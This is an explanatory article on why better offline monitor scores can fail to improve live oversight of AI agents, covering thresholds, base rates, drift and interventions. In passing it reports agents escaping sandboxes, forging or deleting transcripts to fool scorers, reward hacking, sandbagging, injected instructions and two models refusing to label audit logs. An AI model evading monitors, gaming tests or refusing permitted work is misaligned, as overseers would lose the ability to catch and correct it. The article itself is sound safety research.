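# Why better offline monitor scores can make deployed AI oversight worse

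## What a safety monitor's score measures, and what it leaves out

A safety monitor is a model or rule that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and scores how likely something is to be wrong. Increasingly, the monitored systems are agents, which are language models that work through long tasks with little supervision, running code, browsing the web and using other software. A monitor may look for mistakes, unauthorized actions by the agent, or users seeking help with a crime. When the score is high enough, a program blocks the action or a person reviews the case.

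Developers usually choose a monitor by its offline score, which is any measure of its accuracy on a fixed, labelled dataset. Once the monitor is running, though, its alarms stop some work, send other work to reviewers, and alter the records the developer will later use to judge the monitor. The live outcome is what this whole arrangement achieves in harm prevented, tasks completed and cost incurred. The monitor with the better offline score may not give the better live outcome. This can happen in more than one way, and each way takes different evidence to establish.

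### Monitors in use in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) presents monitoring as a way to prevent harm, because detecting worrying behaviour triggers automatic safeguards or a human review. The primer also warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits.

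The monitor is often itself a language model, which commonly reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes as it works), or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Another kind of monitor, the activation probe, is a small classifier that instead takes as its input the numbers inside the network while it runs. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with such probes and adds a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Anthropic has added a third method, in which the model that held a conversation also assesses it. After each of its responses, the model is given a short instruction to report whether the request was harmful, the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence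 explanation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026).

How fast a monitor must work depends on its purpose. Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* separates detection, which tolerates a long delay, from prevention, which needs an alarm in time to stop or repair the damage. At the extreme, a synchronous monitor checks each of the agent's proposed actions before the computer carries it out.

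Much of the monitoring inside AI companies happens after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this "offline monitoring". It covers agents that companies use for their own work, including safety research and model training, where a misaligned model might sabotage the results. Monitors review the agents' transcripts, and human reviewers examine what the monitors flag and decide on a response. "Offline" has a different meaning in "offline score": a monitor has an offline score if someone has tested it on a dataset, whether it blocks commands in real time or reads transcripts an hour late. "After-the-fact monitoring" is a safer name for the practice GovAI describes because it avoids this confusion.

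*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) describes two designs that AI labs use to monitor their internal coding agents. In one, a single frontier model monitors nearly all traffic, except for a small remainder in unusual or local set-ups. In the other, one monitor processes only the agent's output for a limited share of traffic, while a second also processes prompts and samples the riskiest categories most heavily. In both designs, human reviewers receive on the order of tens of cases a week. Where the delay is recorded, a case reaches a person about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. The paper also lists known gaps in coverage, ways for an agent to disable or evade the monitoring, and the risk that a monitor and an agent built on similar models might collude.

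Developers have few real examples of the behaviour they fear, so they test these monitors on synthetic attacks, which are constructed transcripts of an agent doing something harmful, and count how many the monitor flags. GovAI found that the published results give too little detail for outsiders to judge how effective the monitoring is. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the synthetic transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reached a human, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. OpenAI's October account lists a broader set of checks: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system.

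The choice of test cases can affect an offline score more than the choice of monitor. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested the same monitor on synthetic attacks generated in different ways. The monitor missed 0.2% of successful attacks under one method and 23% under another. An offline score therefore depends on the dataset as well as the monitor.

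### The deployed loop

A monitor that reads a coding agent's transcripts inside an AI company can score only the transcripts that reach it. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which says the company's current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. It was not running, so even a perfect offline score would not have helped. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats coverage and capability as separate claims for an outside evaluator to test. Coverage is whether monitors run in every internal setting, and capability is whether they would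 detect a rogue agent if there were one.

The monitor then scores each transcript and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the share of bad cases it catches and the share of good cases it wrongly flags. A test on a fixed dataset evaluates the scoring directly. It also evaluates the threshold if the testers use the deployed system's threshold and the dataset resembles the deployed system's traffic.

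An alarm leads to an intervention (a warning, an undo, a block, a handover to another model or person, or a full stop) or a place in a reviewer's queue. A fixed dataset can show little about what happens next, because its transcripts are finished. If a monitor would have blocked the fourth command in a recorded session, testers can't find out what the agent would have tried fifth. They can measure part of the response by sending synthetic attacks through the whole pipeline and counting how many a human reviewer escalates, as GovAI recommends, but the agent in those transcripts still can't react.

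In deployment, agents and users react to the monitor. An agent may look for another route to a blocked action or abandon a task it was about to finish, and a user may rephrase the request. In the July incident, agents reacted to a monitor that did not exist. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated on site at OpenAI, found that the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. Henry reports that METR found small forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. A dataset of ordinary transcripts would not contain this kind of tampering.

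The logs contain what the agent did, or what remains of it, and the developer derives labels from them. Both the logs and the labels depend on the monitor that was running at the time. If the monitor blocked an action, the log doesn't show what the action would have caused. If it raised no alert, quite possibly nobody reviewed the action. Labels that exist only for the cases a system selected for review are called selective labels, and they make it hard to count what the system missed.

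The labels used to score a monitor can come from another monitor, as they did for Anthropic's self-assessment. On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, so it does not account for harm that both systems miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so some of the flags counted as false positives may be correct.

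Developers use labels to build the next version of the monitor or of related classifiers. Anthropic, for example, has used self-assessment to improve its other classifiers. This creates a feedback loop, because the monitor's output changes what happens next and therefore what this monitor and its successors will later process.

### Reading the numbers

A real case helps distinguish the few measures that recur in dataset tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a June 2026 paper, studies false success, where an agent ends a task by reporting that it is done when it is not. The experiment compared a lightweight detector, built from word statistics and decision trees, with a language model acting as judge. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. For 1,000 runs, those rates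 give the following rounded counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False success | 50 | 19 | 69 |
| No false success | 50 | 881 | 931 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 50 of 69, or 72%. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags, here 50 of 931, or about 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 50 of 100. People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision. A monitor that flags only one good case in twenty can still be wrong in half of its flags, because there are far more good cases than bad ones.

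How much more numerous they are depends on the base rate, the share of real cases in which something is wrong, which is about 7% in the table. Sabotage by an agent is presumably far rarer than a botched task, but the makers of a synthetic test set can include as many attacks as they like. Precision measured on such a set therefore does not carry over to live traffic.

Every figure in the table also depends on the threshold. When the detector flagged 5% of runs instead of 10%, it caught 51% of the false successes. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. Since the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag more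 cases than any team could review, two monitors can have similar values but perform quite differently at the threshold used in deployment.

A monitor's AUROC also depends on which cases are paired. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, from October 2026, splits the usual pooled AUROC into comparisons between different combinations of model and task, and comparisons between a successful and a failed run of the same combination. A monitor that has learned only which tasks are hard can do well on pairs from different tasks, but it would not help an operator identify which of ten attempts at the same task is going wrong.

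Calibration is a separate property. It describes how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 20% of the runs to which it assigns a 20% chance of failure will fail. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. That loss of calibration is harmless if the operator just reviews the top 50 cases each week, but serious if a program blocks any action whose stated risk is above 20%.

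### Three claims to keep apart

People discussing monitors that disappoint in practice often conflate three claims, which we can call no gain, reversal and net harm.

No gain means that the offline score rises but the live outcome does not improve. Suppose a new monitor ranks more attacks above the average harmless transcript, which raises its offline score. If reviewers still read only the top thirty cases a week, and those thirty contain no more attacks than before, the better ranking has no effect on the live outcome. To show no gain, a study needs offline scores for both monitors and a live outcome under each, preferably with traffic assigned to them at random. It also needs enough data to rule out a gain worth having, because a small trial can find no significant difference even when the new monitor helps.

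Reversal is the claim that, of two monitors, the one with the better offline score gives the worse live outcome. For example, one monitor might identify 80 of 100 data thefts, but only from the complete transcript, after the files have gone, while another identifies 60 in time to stop them. The first scores higher on a dataset of finished transcripts, but the second prevents more thefts. Evidence for reversal must show that one monitor does better offline and the other does better live, on comparable traffic and with the same rule for intervening. If the team changed the threshold or the intervention along with the monitor, the live result reflects the combined changes and does not show the effect of the monitor alone.

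An accurate monitor does net harm when a system performs worse with the monitor, and whatever its alarms trigger, than the same system does without them. Showing this requires testing only one monitor. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) reports the leading example, in which interventions triggered by an accurate failure predictor lowered one agent's task success by 26 percentage points.

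A monitor can do net harm without reversal, which occurs when the monitor with the better offline score leads to worse outcomes. A less accurate predictor attached to the same intervention might do even more damage, and the offline scores would then rank the two correctly. Reversal can also occur when both monitors are much better than no monitor. Net harm is a reason to change the intervention or switch it off, while reversal is a reason to distrust the test the developer used to choose the monitor.

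All three claims also depend on which live outcome a study measures. Task success is easy to count and the natural measure for a monitor that predicts failed tasks. For a monitor meant to catch sabotage, preventing one serious incident might justify finishing fewer tasks, but an experiment that counts only finished tasks cannot show whether it did.

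## Summary scores, alarm thresholds and rare events

When harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones, the alarm threshold has to be strict, or reviewers will receive more false alarms than they can read. At a strict threshold, a monitor with a higher AUROC may catch fewer harmful runs than one with a lower AUROC.

### When ROC curves cross

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the curve climbs from (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. This average gives the detection rate at a 60% false-positive rate the same weight as the detection rate at 0.1%.

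Consider an invented example. A company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 20 are harmful, and its reviewers can take about 200 false alarms. Since 99,980 runs are harmless, 200 false alarms correspond to a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The company has to choose between two monitors whose ROC curves consist of straight lines. Monitor A's curve joins (0, 0), (0.002, 0.70) and (1, 1). Monitor B's curve joins (0, 0), (0.002, 0.50), (0.05, 0.95) and (1, 1). Adding up the areas under the segments gives each AUROC:

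- Monitor A: 0.0007 + 0.8483 ≈ 0.85
- Monitor B: 0.0005 + 0.0348 + 0.9263 ≈ 0.96

| Invented example | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Harmful runs caught at a 0.2% false-positive rate | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Precision with 200 false alarms | 14/214 = 6.5% | 10/210 = 4.8% |
| Harmful runs caught at a 5% false-positive rate | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Precision with about 5,000 false alarms | 0.3% | 0.4% |

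B has a much higher AUROC, but at the threshold that keeps false alarms within reviewers' capacity, it catches four fewer harmful runs a day than the other monitor. B catches more only at false-positive rates above about 2.4%, where the curves cross. At that rate, reviewers would face 2,400 false alarms a day, twelve times what they can handle. The AUROC barely reflects performance within reviewers' capacity, because false-positive rates up to 0.2% cover only 0.2% of the horizontal axis. Even perfect detection in that range would add at most 0.002 to the total. If the company stops every harmful run that its reviewers confirm, choosing B for its higher AUROC means it stops fewer harmful runs.

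Tests on real data show that AUROC and detection can be only loosely related. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) evaluated monitors that combined activation probes with the visible text. One monitor, for recognising high-stakes inputs, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Another, for predicting when a model would refuse a request, had a lower AUROC of 0.935 but caught 72% of refusals at its own 5% threshold. The monitors were tested on different data, so these figures do not show which is better. An exploratory comparison on the refusal data is closer to the invented example, because a change that lowered the AUROC improved the result at a 10% false-alarm budget. Both measures were offline, and Gao did not test the reversal live.

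The most extreme result in the paper comes from AgentDojo, a test environment in which the data an agent reads contains hidden hostile instructions. Just after a small agent had read such instructions, the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

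Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any harmless attempt. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of single attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the rate to 5% per case therefore requires a much stricter threshold than keeping it to 5% per attempt, and an AUROC computed on single attempts does not reflect the difference. Gao chose ten attempts as a stress test for systems that retry tasks, so an agent that runs once would not have this higher false-alarm rate. The sample had 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao had required in advance. Still, if the cases are independent, detecting none of the 38 makes a true detection rate above about 8% unlikely.

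A developer can't safely reuse one monitor's threshold for another, even if both have the same AUROC. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) asked six language models to estimate the probability that a response contained reward hacking, which means satisfying a test without doing the intended task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both had an AUROC of 0.960. When every response with a stated probability of at least 50% was flagged, Gemini's false-positive rate was 2.2% and Grok's was 9.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Grok became unavailable commercially before it could be run on one of the six datasets. A higher threshold might also have reduced Grok's false alarms with little loss of detection. But a developer who replaced Gemini with Grok and kept the same threshold could expect several times as many false alarms.

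### Base rates and precision

In the invented example even the better choice, A, is wrong in more than nine alarms out of ten. Bayes' rule explains why. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then:

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For monitor A, *d* is 0.70, *f* is 0.002 and *b* is 0.0002, which gives a precision of 6.5%. Improving detection hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all 20 harmful runs at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 20/220, or 9%. For half of A's alarms to be correct while it still caught 14 harmful runs, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 7,000 harmless runs.

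Computer security researchers met this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. Intrusion detection systems search a computer's audit records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate limits how well such a system can perform. People tend to neglect the base rate when they judge what an alarm means. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) illustrate the argument with a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions that leave ten records each, and a single security officer. On a day with two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 bad records but wrongly flagged one harmless record in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms. To raise two correct alarms for every false one, it could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

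The same arithmetic applies when AI systems audit the logs of other AI systems. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, some of which show reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR's best monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its researchers could cope with a false-positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

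Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran these tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. METR made the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to sabotage its work and then editing the instructions out of the model's reasoning, and it warns that such examples are often obvious.

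A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts detection of reward hacking at about 98% and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, but precision depends on how often runs are bad. An auditor with 98% detection and a 5% false-positive rate would reach 40% only if about 3% of runs were bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. At 2%, the same auditor's precision would be 29%. At the invented company's rate of 20 harmful runs in 100,000, it would raise about 250 false alarms for each catch. MALT can't be used to estimate which ratio to expect, because METR says the way it selected transcripts makes the frequency of bad runs meaningless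 as a base rate.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors do not look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Those estimates can be unreliable when misbehaviour is very rare. Suppose the invented company estimated the number of harmful runs from the number of flags, using an auditor it believed had a 5% false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5.1%, there would be 100 extra false alarms, five times the number of harmful runs.

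### Why a threshold moves after deployment

A threshold is a number on the monitor's score scale. Its false-positive rate depends on the distribution of scores among harmless runs, which can change even if the threshold doesn't. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but more harmless runs would cross the threshold.

This can happen even before a monitor is deployed. Gao used one part of the AgentDojo data to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the test cases, the actual rates were 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. A similar doubling at the invented company would send reviewers 400 false alarms a day. If they could still read only 214 alarms and picked them at random, they would reach about seven of the 14 harmful runs that monitor A had flagged, even though the monitor's detection rate had not changed.

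Long inputs are a common cause of such shifts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. When a probe averages its score over a whole prompt, a long document can dilute the effect of a short harmful passage. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each part of the text, flagged too many harmless long prompts. The team's MultiMax design takes the highest score that each of several learned detectors gives to any single token, or piece of text, and adds these scores together. It was more accurate on long prompts than the other designs. Training directly on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The work informed probes Google has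 since put into production, but Kramár and colleagues report that conversations with several turns and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, still cause problems.

A new kind of traffic can also lower detection at an unchanged threshold. For the four strongest monitors that Quan and colleagues ran on all six datasets, the detection rate was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of agents using tools than on the rest. The datasets also differ in length, task and labelling method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Changes to the transcript format had less predictable effects. Removing the model's reasoning text raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. If the monitor's own model is replaced, the new one may refuse the task. When Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus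 5 as auditors with METR's original prompt, both refused to label the logs.

Activation probes and similar classifiers are especially vulnerable to updates of the monitored model, because their inputs are that model's internal numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, then froze the classifier and added artificial noise to the embeddings. At a noise level of 0.02, the AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance, and 72% of the errors were made with confidence above 0.8. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched only that figure would have had little warning.

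The noise was probably larger than it sounds. Sahoo and colleagues equate a noise level of 0.02 with turning an embedding by about one degree. That is correct if the noise has a total length of 0.02, compared with 1 for the embedding. But their formula for random noise applies a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. Over 896 coordinates, the size of the smaller embeddings they used, this adds up to a length of about 0.6 and a turn of roughly 30 degrees. They also warn in their appendix that real model updates may cause a different kind of drift. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a broken classifier can remain confident than that a minor update will break one.

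### Choosing and maintaining a threshold

The simplest remedy is to compare monitors by their detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent does only its assigned task. The fixed rate has to be low enough that reviewers can check the flagged runs. At 5%, monitor B in the invented example catches 95% of harmful runs and A catches 71%, so the company would still choose B, the wrong monitor.

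Partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, has the same weakness. Dividing by the largest possible area puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.2%, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.25, which is the right order. With a limit of 5%, B scores higher than A, 0.71 to 0.69, because most of the area below that limit comes from thresholds the company cannot use.

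Measuring performance at very low false-positive rates also takes many harmless runs with reliable labels. METR had people check 1,014 benign transcripts in MALT, and at a rate of 0.2% the threshold would depend on the two with the highest scores. Another 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, but METR estimates that about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, are wrong. A 0.2% rate allows only 16 of these transcripts above the threshold, and a good monitor might give many of the mislabelled ones high scores. A developer who took them for false alarms would set the threshold far too high. METR's monitors also rated transcripts from 0 to 10 but rarely used the values in between, so there may be no threshold that gives the desired rate.

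Risk control takes account of the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to a monitor that scores a response step by step and raises an alarm the first time the safety score drops below a threshold. A false alarm at any step counts against the whole response, which avoids the mistake of treating a rate per step as a rate per response. The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, ε, and tries different thresholds on *n* harmless responses set aside for calibration. If a threshold causes *k* false alarms, the method accepts it when:

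(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

The calibration procedure uses the highest threshold that meets the false-alarm limit, since that one catches the most harmful responses. With 999 harmless responses and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause up to 49 false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that exceeds the limit. A stricter version replaces the observed false-alarm rate with an upper confidence bound. This keeps the true rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, but it usually needs more data and catches fewer harmful responses.

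Gao gives a formula for the smallest calibration set that can support this stricter guarantee. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. If a fixed threshold has a true false-positive rate of α, the chance that all *m* cases score at or below it is (1 − α)^*m*. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires that chance to be at most 5% when α is 5%, so the developer needs at least 59 cases. One of Gao's datasets had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold. The invented company's limit of 0.2% would require 1,497 harmless cases, compared with 499 for the guarantee that holds on average. A developer who meets the minimum still doesn't know how many harmful runs the threshold will catch.

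In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, the thresholds that Schirmer and colleagues set kept false alarms within the specified limits and raised correct alarms earlier than a more complex statistical method did. The detection rate depended heavily on the underlying score. It came close to 100% on a dataset that the scoring model had been specifically trained for, but stayed below 80% on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming. The false-alarm limits in their comparison of different scores ran from 5% to 50%, which is far too high for monitoring rare sabotage. The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the calibration data and live traffic come from the same distribution, so the drift described above can invalidate it. Even when the guarantee holds overall, false alarms may concentrate on one group of users. Kramár and colleagues note, for instance, that harmful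 cybersecurity requests closely resemble those of people defending their systems.

Google's researchers also reduced their dependence on a single threshold by using two. Their probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. The team also reports that one combination of probe and Flash had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. However, harmful prompts that the probe scores low enough to clear never reach the language model, so it cannot correct the probe's most confident misses.

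If harmful runs are rare enough, an operator can track the false-positive rate after deployment without labels, because almost every run is harmless and the share of runs flagged is close to the false-positive rate. At the invented company, monitor A flags 0.214% of runs when its false-positive rate is 0.2%. A sudden rise in the false-positive rate to 0.4% would be obvious within a day, and the operator could raise the threshold. A loss of detection is much harder to notice. If A's detection rate fell from 70% to 10%, its daily flags would drop from about 214 to 202, which is less than the ordinary day-to-day variation in false alarms. To discover the loss, the company would have to keep sending known harmful examples through the live monitor and counting how many it flags.

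## When an accurate alarm leads to a worse action

A monitor's correct warning that an agent is about to fail is useful only if there is a better option than letting the agent continue. Undoing the agent's last step may lead it to take a worse one, and a stronger model may take over when the task can no longer be completed. Some alarms will also be false, and acting on those interrupts runs that were going well.

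### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues, whose experiment produced the 26-point drop mentioned earlier, measure these effects by running each task twice, once with the agent alone and once with a critic (their name for a monitor that predicts failure) that can intervene. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
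| Agent alone fails | A | C (recoveries) |
| Agent alone succeeds | B (disruptions) | D |

Let *N* be the number of tasks and *p* the agent's failure rate when it works alone, (A + C)/*N*. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, C/(A + C). The disruption rate *d* is the share of the agent's successes that the intervention spoils, B/(B + D). Intervening gains C tasks and loses B, so:

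change in success rate = (C − B)/*N* = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

This is positive when *p·r* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*, or equivalently when *p*(*r* + *d*) is greater than *d*. Intervention therefore helps only if the agent's failure rate is above a break-even value:

*p*\* = *d* / (*r* + *d*)

An agent that completes most of its tasks has few failures to rescue and many successes to lose.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89% of the tasks on its own. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes, which puts the break-even failure rate at 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Since the agent failed more often than that, the formula predicts a gain:

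0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

That is 4.5 percentage points. With the same recovery and disruption rates, an agent that failed only half its tasks would lose 22 points.

The monitor's accuracy is part of both rates. If runs without an alarm turn out as they would have anyway, then:

*r* = share of failing runs flagged × share of those that the intervention rescues

*d* = share of successful runs flagged × share of those that the intervention spoils

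A test on a fixed dataset can estimate how many runs of each kind the monitor flags, but not how many the intervention will rescue or spoil, because that depends on the intervention and on how the agent responds. A perfect monitor would make *d* zero by flagging every failing run and no successful ones, but the gain would still be limited to the failures the intervention can rescue.

### A critic that lowered task success

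The critic in the main experiment was a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two benchmarks, HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use. Each step was labeled by whether the whole attempt succeeded. On held-out tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94.

The critic then oversaw three agents on both benchmarks and on ALFWorld, which was not in its training data. When it put the probability of failure above 60%, a program intervened with either a rollback or a warning. A rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while a warning left the action in place and told the agent that it might fail. The researchers tested four variants, using each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones. Agents could take up to 15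 actions and receive up to three interventions per task.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Change across the four variants, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
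| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

MiniMax lost at least 25 points on HotPotQA and GAIA under every variant. The best result was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen on ALFWorld, from warnings based on raw probabilities. The gain had a *p*-value of 0.014, but the researchers treat it only as evidence of direction because their test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more.

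Changing the threshold did not remove the loss. With rollback on HotPotQA, Qwen completed between 43% and 54% of tasks at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 57% when it worked alone. It completed 51% when the critic chose where to intervene at the usual threshold, and 49% when a program intervened equally often at random steps. The experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small, so there is little evidence that the critic's timing helped.

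Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a more detailed one that the agent's own model wrote for the situation. This raised Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without warnings, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

All the HotPotQA disruptions occurred on tasks that the agent had solved within two steps when working alone. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Qwen had the right answer at once, but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling that the question required. MiniMax's share of runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because repeated interventions used up its steps, so a higher step limit might have reduced the damage. Allowing intervention only after step 5 brought Qwen to 53% on HotPotQA, but a similar restriction on ALFWorld rollbacks left it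 at 4.3%, below the 5.8% it achieved alone.

To estimate what perfect prediction could achieve, the researchers counted the effect of rollback only on tasks that the agent alone had failed. Success on HotPotQA rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Always picking the better of two finished attempts would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points. They conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than the agent's ability to use a correction. The small gains from perfect prediction support that view, but for MiniMax it would have turned a loss of 25.5 points into a gain of 4, so a monitor with far fewer false alarms could have avoided most of the damage.

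The critic's live alarms were also much less selective than one would expect from an AUROC of 0.94. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen alone completed 58, yet the critic intervened at least three times in 78. At most 42 of those 78 were tasks Qwen failed alone, so the critic interrupted at least 36 that Qwen could complete unaided. Some of the later alarms may have been correct, since the first intervention could already have derailed the run. The offline test may also have overstated the critic's accuracy, because its 1,372 steps came from only 21 tasks, and a critic that mainly recognised hard tasks could have scored well.

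The recovery and disruption rates also need caution because they seem to rest on few runs. The pilot's figures are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, of which the agent alone completed 16. If so, intervention spoiled 9 of the 16 successes and rescued 16 of the 134 failures, a net gain of seven runs. If intervention had no net effect and the runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. In the full test of 202 tasks, Qwen alone completed 5.8%, compared with 10.7% in the pilot. At that lower success rate, the pilot's values of *r* and *d* predict a gain of about 8 points, but the actual gain was at most 2.1 points with rollback and 2.8 with warnings. The pilot, which Vasudev and colleagues recommend as a check before deployment, thus predicted the direction of the effect correctly but greatly overstated its size.

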